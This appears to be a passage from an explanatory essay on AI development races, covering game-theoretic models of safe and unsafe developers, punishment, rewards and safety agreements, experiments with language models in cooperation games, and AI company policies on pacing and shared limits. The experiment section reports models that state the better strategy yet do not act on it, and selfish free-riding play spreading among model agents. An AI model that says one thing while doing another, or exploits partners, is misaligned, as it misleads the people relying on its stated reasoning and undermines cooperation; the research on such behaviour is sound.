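With no persona or a cautious one, players in last place took more risks, as the "falling behind" account of human play suggests, but with bolder personas the leaders took more risks. Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal reflects which players get into the lead, a problem that also complicates the human data.

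The first two rows could also be misleading because tied players count as leaders. If everyone plays Safe, every move in the race counts as a Safe move by a leader. A player can be last only after someone else has played Unsafe. For GPT-5.4-nano, rank made little difference with any persona.

### Models against fixed partners

Testing a model against partners with known strategies better shows how it responds to others. Huynh, Pham and colleagues did this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), though with a different game. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, all of them lose their savings with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below 50% and exactly 120 units when p is above 50%.

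Four of the five models tested paid about an equal share of the target at every risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and the money was wasted. When asked separately which strategy earned more, three of the models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) usually answered correctly at both low and high risk but kept paying the same amount. A comprehension test like the one for Qwen is therefore not enough, because a model can give the right answer and not act on it.

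The partners' behaviour affected how much most models paid. For four of them, it explained between 69% and 92% of the variation, while the risk level explained at most 5%. But the models played only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners perfectly, and in all of those the best reply happened to be the equal share.

The instructions may be part of the problem, since the basic prompt didn't include the player's goal. When a new prompt specified that only the player's own payoff mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna paid about 8 units at 10% risk and 20 at 90%. The other models still paid similar amounts at low and high risk.

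Huynh and colleagues then used the measured payoffs to simulate models imitating one another, much as in the evolutionary model of the race. In a population of six, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute less than its partners and often caused the group to miss its target. In a population of 30, at medium and high risk, it favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its share. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that imitation led to selfish play and poor results when larger groups played together. A model's success against copies of itself therefore poorly predicts whether it would spread.

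### What can these races show about strategy?

Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested. Their races leave out communication, regulation and shared harm. Because no model raced against a different one, the results can't show which model's strategy would earn the most in a race among different models.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) treats experiments of this kind as a way to test theoretical ideas and generate hypotheses, not as a replacement for experiments with people. One practical advantage is that a researcher can put a model in exactly the same position many times. Pham and colleagues replayed saved positions to test the effect of wording. The same method could distinguish copying a rival from trying to catch up, which the human data could not do. A researcher would change the rival's last move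 while keeping the distance between the players the same.

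## Can sanctions or agreements succeed where copying fails?

A copying developer can respond to an Unsafe rival only by playing Unsafe too. In a short race, this hardly hurts the rival, who already has the lead it needs. Developers could instead accept a loss to slow an unsafe rival down, or agree before the race to play Safe and punish anyone who breaks the agreement. In evolutionary models, both approaches make safe play spread at risk levels where copying can't. But both require developers to see what their rivals are doing, which real AI companies often can't do.

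### Slowing an unsafe rival

In their 2020 paper on incentives, Han and colleagues added a punishing strategy, PS, to the short race. PS always plays Safe. When its rival plays Unsafe, PS gives up some of its own speed to slow the rival in the next round. A real company might punish a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate with it.

Take the earlier example of a short race, with W = 100, s = 1.5, a prize of 10,000 points and a maximum setback risk p of 60%. The paper's formulas give these payoffs per round when an always unsafe (AU) developer meets different rivals:

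| AU's rival | AU expects | The rival expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe (AS) | 61.0 | 0.6 |
| Conditionally safe (CS) | 60.8 | 2.0 |
| PS, both lose 1.5 steps of speed | 0 | −1 |
| PS, loses 0.3 steps and costs AU 1 | 1.7 | 71.5 |

Copying costs AU about 0.2 points per round, while punishment costs it nearly everything because it loses the prize.

In the third row, both developers stop making progress, so the race never ends and nobody wins. Punishing lowers PS's payoff by only 1.6 points per round, because a safe developer facing AU was going to lose anyway. It lowers AU's payoff by 61. In most models of cooperation, punishment works only if it harms the punisher much less than the offender. Han and colleagues found that in this race it can work even when both lose the same amount of speed.

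A punisher that stops the race leaves AU with only the half-prize it gets against its own kind. With a large prize B and an unsafe speed of s, PS then risk-dominates AU if

B/2W > (1 − p) × sB/2W, which means p > 1 − 1/s.

When s is 1.5, this is 33%. Above that same risk, developers earn more if they all play Safe, so punishers have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone.

This result requires a punishment strong enough to stop both developers. If each loses less speed than s, AU still wins, but only after a longer race of r rounds. The condition becomes

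p > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

(The paper prints 2Wr instead of 2W/r, which doesn't fit its own results for very weak and very strong punishment.) For the race above, this gives:

| Speed that each developer loses | PS has the advantage above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.25 | 50% |
| 1.5 or more | 33% |

Even the strongest version of punishment has trouble spreading when few developers use it. At 60% risk, a lone PS developer among AU developers earns −1 while they earn about 31 each, and PS doesn't overtake AU until about 38% of developers use it.

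Once punishers are common, AS developers can become more common by chance, because the two behave the same way unless they face an unsafe rival. AU can then exploit the AS developers, so the population may cycle through all three strategies. The punishers' protection against AU is fairly durable, though. If punishers can stop the race and the risk of a setback is 60%, an AU newcomer earns more than the safe developers only when at least 84% of those developers are AS.

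### Punishing risk-taking when risk is low

In the last row of the first table, PS slows to 0.7 steps per round and AU to 0.5, so the careful developer wins the race. This kind of punishment gives PS the advantage over AU at any level of risk, including levels at which developers would earn more if they all played Unsafe.

At 10% risk, for example, developers earn about 69 points per round when they all play Unsafe and 51 when they all play Safe. A lone punisher among unsafe developers earns 71.5, so others copy it. Once everyone has switched, they earn about a quarter less than before. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, a judgment based only on developers' earnings.

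How well punishment works therefore depends on how well the punisher knows the risk. Han and colleagues suggest it for technologies whose danger is clear early on, such as new aircraft and medical products.

Their model also lets only safe developers slow their rivals. They acknowledge that a company could use the same means, such as a cyberattack, simply to get ahead. If AU developers could slow their rivals too, safe developers might lose the advantage that punishment gives them.

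### Rewarding a safe rival

A rewarding strategy, RS, always plays Safe and speeds up any rival that does the same, by sharing knowledge or staff, for example. If the reward adds g to the rival's speed and costs the giver h, RS has the advantage over AU when

p > 1 − (1 + g − h)/(3s).

A reward that takes away as many steps as it adds leaves the threshold at 78%, the same as for AS. A reward that adds 3 steps per round and takes away 1.5 lowers the threshold to 44%.

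AS developers accept rewards but never return them. With the larger reward, two RS developers each earn 126 points per round. When RS meets AS, the AS developer pulls ahead with RS's help and earns 401, while RS earns 1. RS developers therefore stay rare, but they still make the population safer because they can displace AU where AS could not. AS then displaces RS, and the population stays safe until AU invades again.

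Han and colleagues found that punishment usually reduces Unsafe play at least as well as rewards do. The exceptions were rewards that greatly lowered the giver's payoff but raised the receiver's by much more, like the one above, which reduced Unsafe play more than the equivalent punishment at 75% risk. When both strategies are available, PS displaces RS because PS players receive rewards without giving any.

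Rewards do no damage when the risk is low, because AU still takes over, as it would without them. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. But their model assumes that a reward makes a careful developer faster without making its work riskier, which might not be true in practice.

### Agreeing before the race starts

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a form of punishment that doesn't depend on knowing the risk. Before the race, two developers can agree to play Safe in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, and developers are punished only for breaking it. A developer that openly refuses to sign can play Unsafe without punishment.

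They compare five strategies:

| Strategy | Signs? | If both sign | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Safe, never punishes | Unsafe |
| AS-out | No | | Safe |
| AU-in | Yes | Unsafe, breaking its promise | Unsafe |
| AU-out | No | | Unsafe |
| PS | Yes | Safe, punishes a rival that cheats | Unsafe |

This PS differs from the earlier punisher in one important way, which is that it plays Unsafe against anyone who won't sign. When PS meets AU-out, they both play Unsafe and finish level. PS therefore earns exactly what AU-out developers earn from each other, apart from any cost of offering the agreement. When two PS developers meet, they play Safe. These are their payoffs per round in the same race as before:

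| Pairing | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS and PS | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| PS and AU-out, or two AU-outs | 69.3 | 30.8 | 7.7 |

PS does better than AU-out once the risk exceeds about 34%, which is also the point where developers start to get a higher payoff if everyone plays Safe. PS doesn't need to make up a large share of the population first, because refusing to play Safe with non-signers doesn't lower its payoff.

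PS learns what a rival like AU-out will do before the first move, when the rival refuses to sign the agreement, so it doesn't fall behind while finding out, as CS does.

In simulations of 100 developers, Han and colleagues found that AU-out was most common at low risk, where it suits developers. PS took over in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At 60% risk, developers played Unsafe less often with agreements than with punishment alone at most of the punishment strengths tested. At 75% and 90%, they mostly played Safe either way. The results were similar when selection was ten times weaker or stronger.

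AS-out, which plays Safe without signing, is reportedly most common at the highest risks. This is hard to reconcile with the rules, because PS and AS-in both play Unsafe against AS-out and would take the whole prize. The payoffs seem to favour PS and AS-in instead. Developers using any of these three strategies play Safe with others using the same one, so the conclusion about safety doesn't change.

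### Catching the cheats

AU-in signs the agreement and then breaks it, exploiting rivals who keep it. At a 60% risk of a setback, it earns 61 points per round against AS-in, which never punishes, while honest signers earn 51 against each other. Against PS, which does punish, AU-in earns only 1.7 if the punishment is efficient.

If punishing slows PS as much as it slows the cheat, by 1 step per round each, AU-in still wins the race slowly and earns about 22, which is too little to invade a group of punishers. But a lone PS among cheats earns −1 while the cheats earn about 31, so cheats are hard to remove once they are common. Han and colleagues also found that cheats survived when punishment was inefficient.

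In another version of the model, an institution such as the European Union or the United Nations punished cheats, so enforcement didn't burden honest signers. The results were similar, but weaker in the dilemma zone when the penalty was only 0.5 steps. That penalty cancels AU-in's extra speed, but if it starts only after the first Unsafe round, the cheat keeps its half-step lead and still wins. When the institution punished all Unsafe play and developers couldn't stay outside an agreement, Safe play also spread at low risks where it made developers worse off.

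All these results assume that developers or the institution notice every Unsafe move by the next round and never accuse anyone wrongly. Even an efficient punishment can fail if detection is slow. In the race above, where PS slows to 0.7 and the cheat to 0.5, a cheat that would need 67 rounds to finish unhindered still wins if it hides its Unsafe work for the first 37.

Someone must also be able to enforce the agreement. Han and colleagues expect legal contracts to do this, which is plausible for two companies in one country but less so for states. The paper on incentives cites treaties on climate, timber and fisheries as evidence that states are hard to monitor and compel.

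The commitment model has only two developers in each race. The paper says the results should carry over to larger groups, but it doesn't test this. If an agreement among five developers needed all five signatures, one refusal would make the other four play Unsafe too.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Some AI companies have published policies that depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company will handle models that could help cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the "High" level of capability, and at the "Critical" level it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

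These rules resemble unconditional caution above a certain level of capability, except that OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

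This is a limited form of copying. A CS developer automatically and fully matches an Unsafe rival, whereas OpenAI would stop short of the rival's level and could choose not to move at all. The CS developer copies to avoid being left behind, while OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's unsafe release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The race models suggest one reason for concern: the least careful developer could lower everyone else's standards. If several companies had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above that developer's level. The four conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met, and it assesses its rivals' safeguards from public evidence, which may be thin.

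### Anthropic's unilateral steps

Anthropic's most recent steps are closer to unconditional caution, although much smaller than a pause. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he says no safety incident prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

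Anthropic has also begun to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. It committed to this without waiting for its rivals, as Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Amodei still opposes stopping AI development because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

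Anthropic also hopes that rivals will copy its good practices, in what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. In the race model, however, rivals imitate a safe developer only if it earns more, and in a short race it earns almost nothing against AU. If safety helps a company recruit staff and win customers, the payoff from playing Safe rises.

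Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to go faster. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company is racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, in order to lead on safety, and that others follow it in both racing and safety. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards inadequate, so accepting a faster race in order to spread them looks like a bad trade. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but argues that a leading company can also do more to raise other companies' standards.

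The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the new steps but thought them too small. In its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research, which looks more useful. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later.

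Lifland's group thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress. American companies are at most about a year ahead of Chinese ones, so they could not slow down for that long without an international agreement. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. This fallback is also a conditional strategy, but the United States would base its pace on the gap between the two countries rather than on China's last move.

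### Proposals for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the heads of OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Leading laboratories would agree on the limits and show that their safeguards work before crossing each one. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

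OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring such limits by pretraining loss or perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each laboratory could adopt the same limits on its own and promise not to cross one until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

Limits that companies adopt for themselves resemble the agreements that Han and colleagues modelled, except in how they are enforced. In the model, a developer that breaks a promise loses its speed and usually the prize. A company that breaks its own limit faces no such penalty unless a government or the other companies impose one.

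Four days after Altman and Brockman's proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures in response to OpenAI's, a small example of copying a cooperative move. Pachocki had accepted that OpenAI's opening move had a drawback, since publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

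Kaplan doubts that loss alone can support a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable. Mowshowitz, however, considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures.

Amodei wants legislation as well as voluntary steps. The proposals include mandatory testing and a government power to block the release, or even the training, of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Such legislation is closer to an institution that punishes all Unsafe play than to a voluntary agreement, because a company couldn't avoid the rules by refusing to sign. But the government would again face the problem of knowing how large the risk is. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects disputes over its use because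 the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped.

### What rivals can see

Real safety work is much harder to observe than a move in the model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, got unusually good access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the published version leaves out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic said this was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

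This is a reasonable concern for a company in a race, but it makes the company's actions harder for rivals to check. Outside evaluators can partly solve this problem by seeing confidential evidence and publishing only their conclusions. Those conclusions may still be uncertain. METR found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Companies could also publish standard figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. The figures would help show how fast a company is moving, but a rival would still have to judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for that pace.

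Companies also make decisions at different times, rather than in simultaneous rounds, and often reveal them late. Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, after the delay had begun. The length of this lag matters a great deal in a short race. If it is longer than one round, a copying developer falls even further behind. If CS could see an Unsafe move and match it within the same round, it would never fall behind, and safe play would have the advantage from a risk of about 34% instead of 77%. Quick and reliable monitoring could therefore achieve much of what a formal agreement does.

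A company's conduct is better evidence of its strategy than its published policy. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees its framework, and the company can rewrite the framework. Amodei points to occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. Outsiders can learn most from what a company does after a rival has cut corners, because until then a developer that always plays safe and one that copies its rivals may behave identically.
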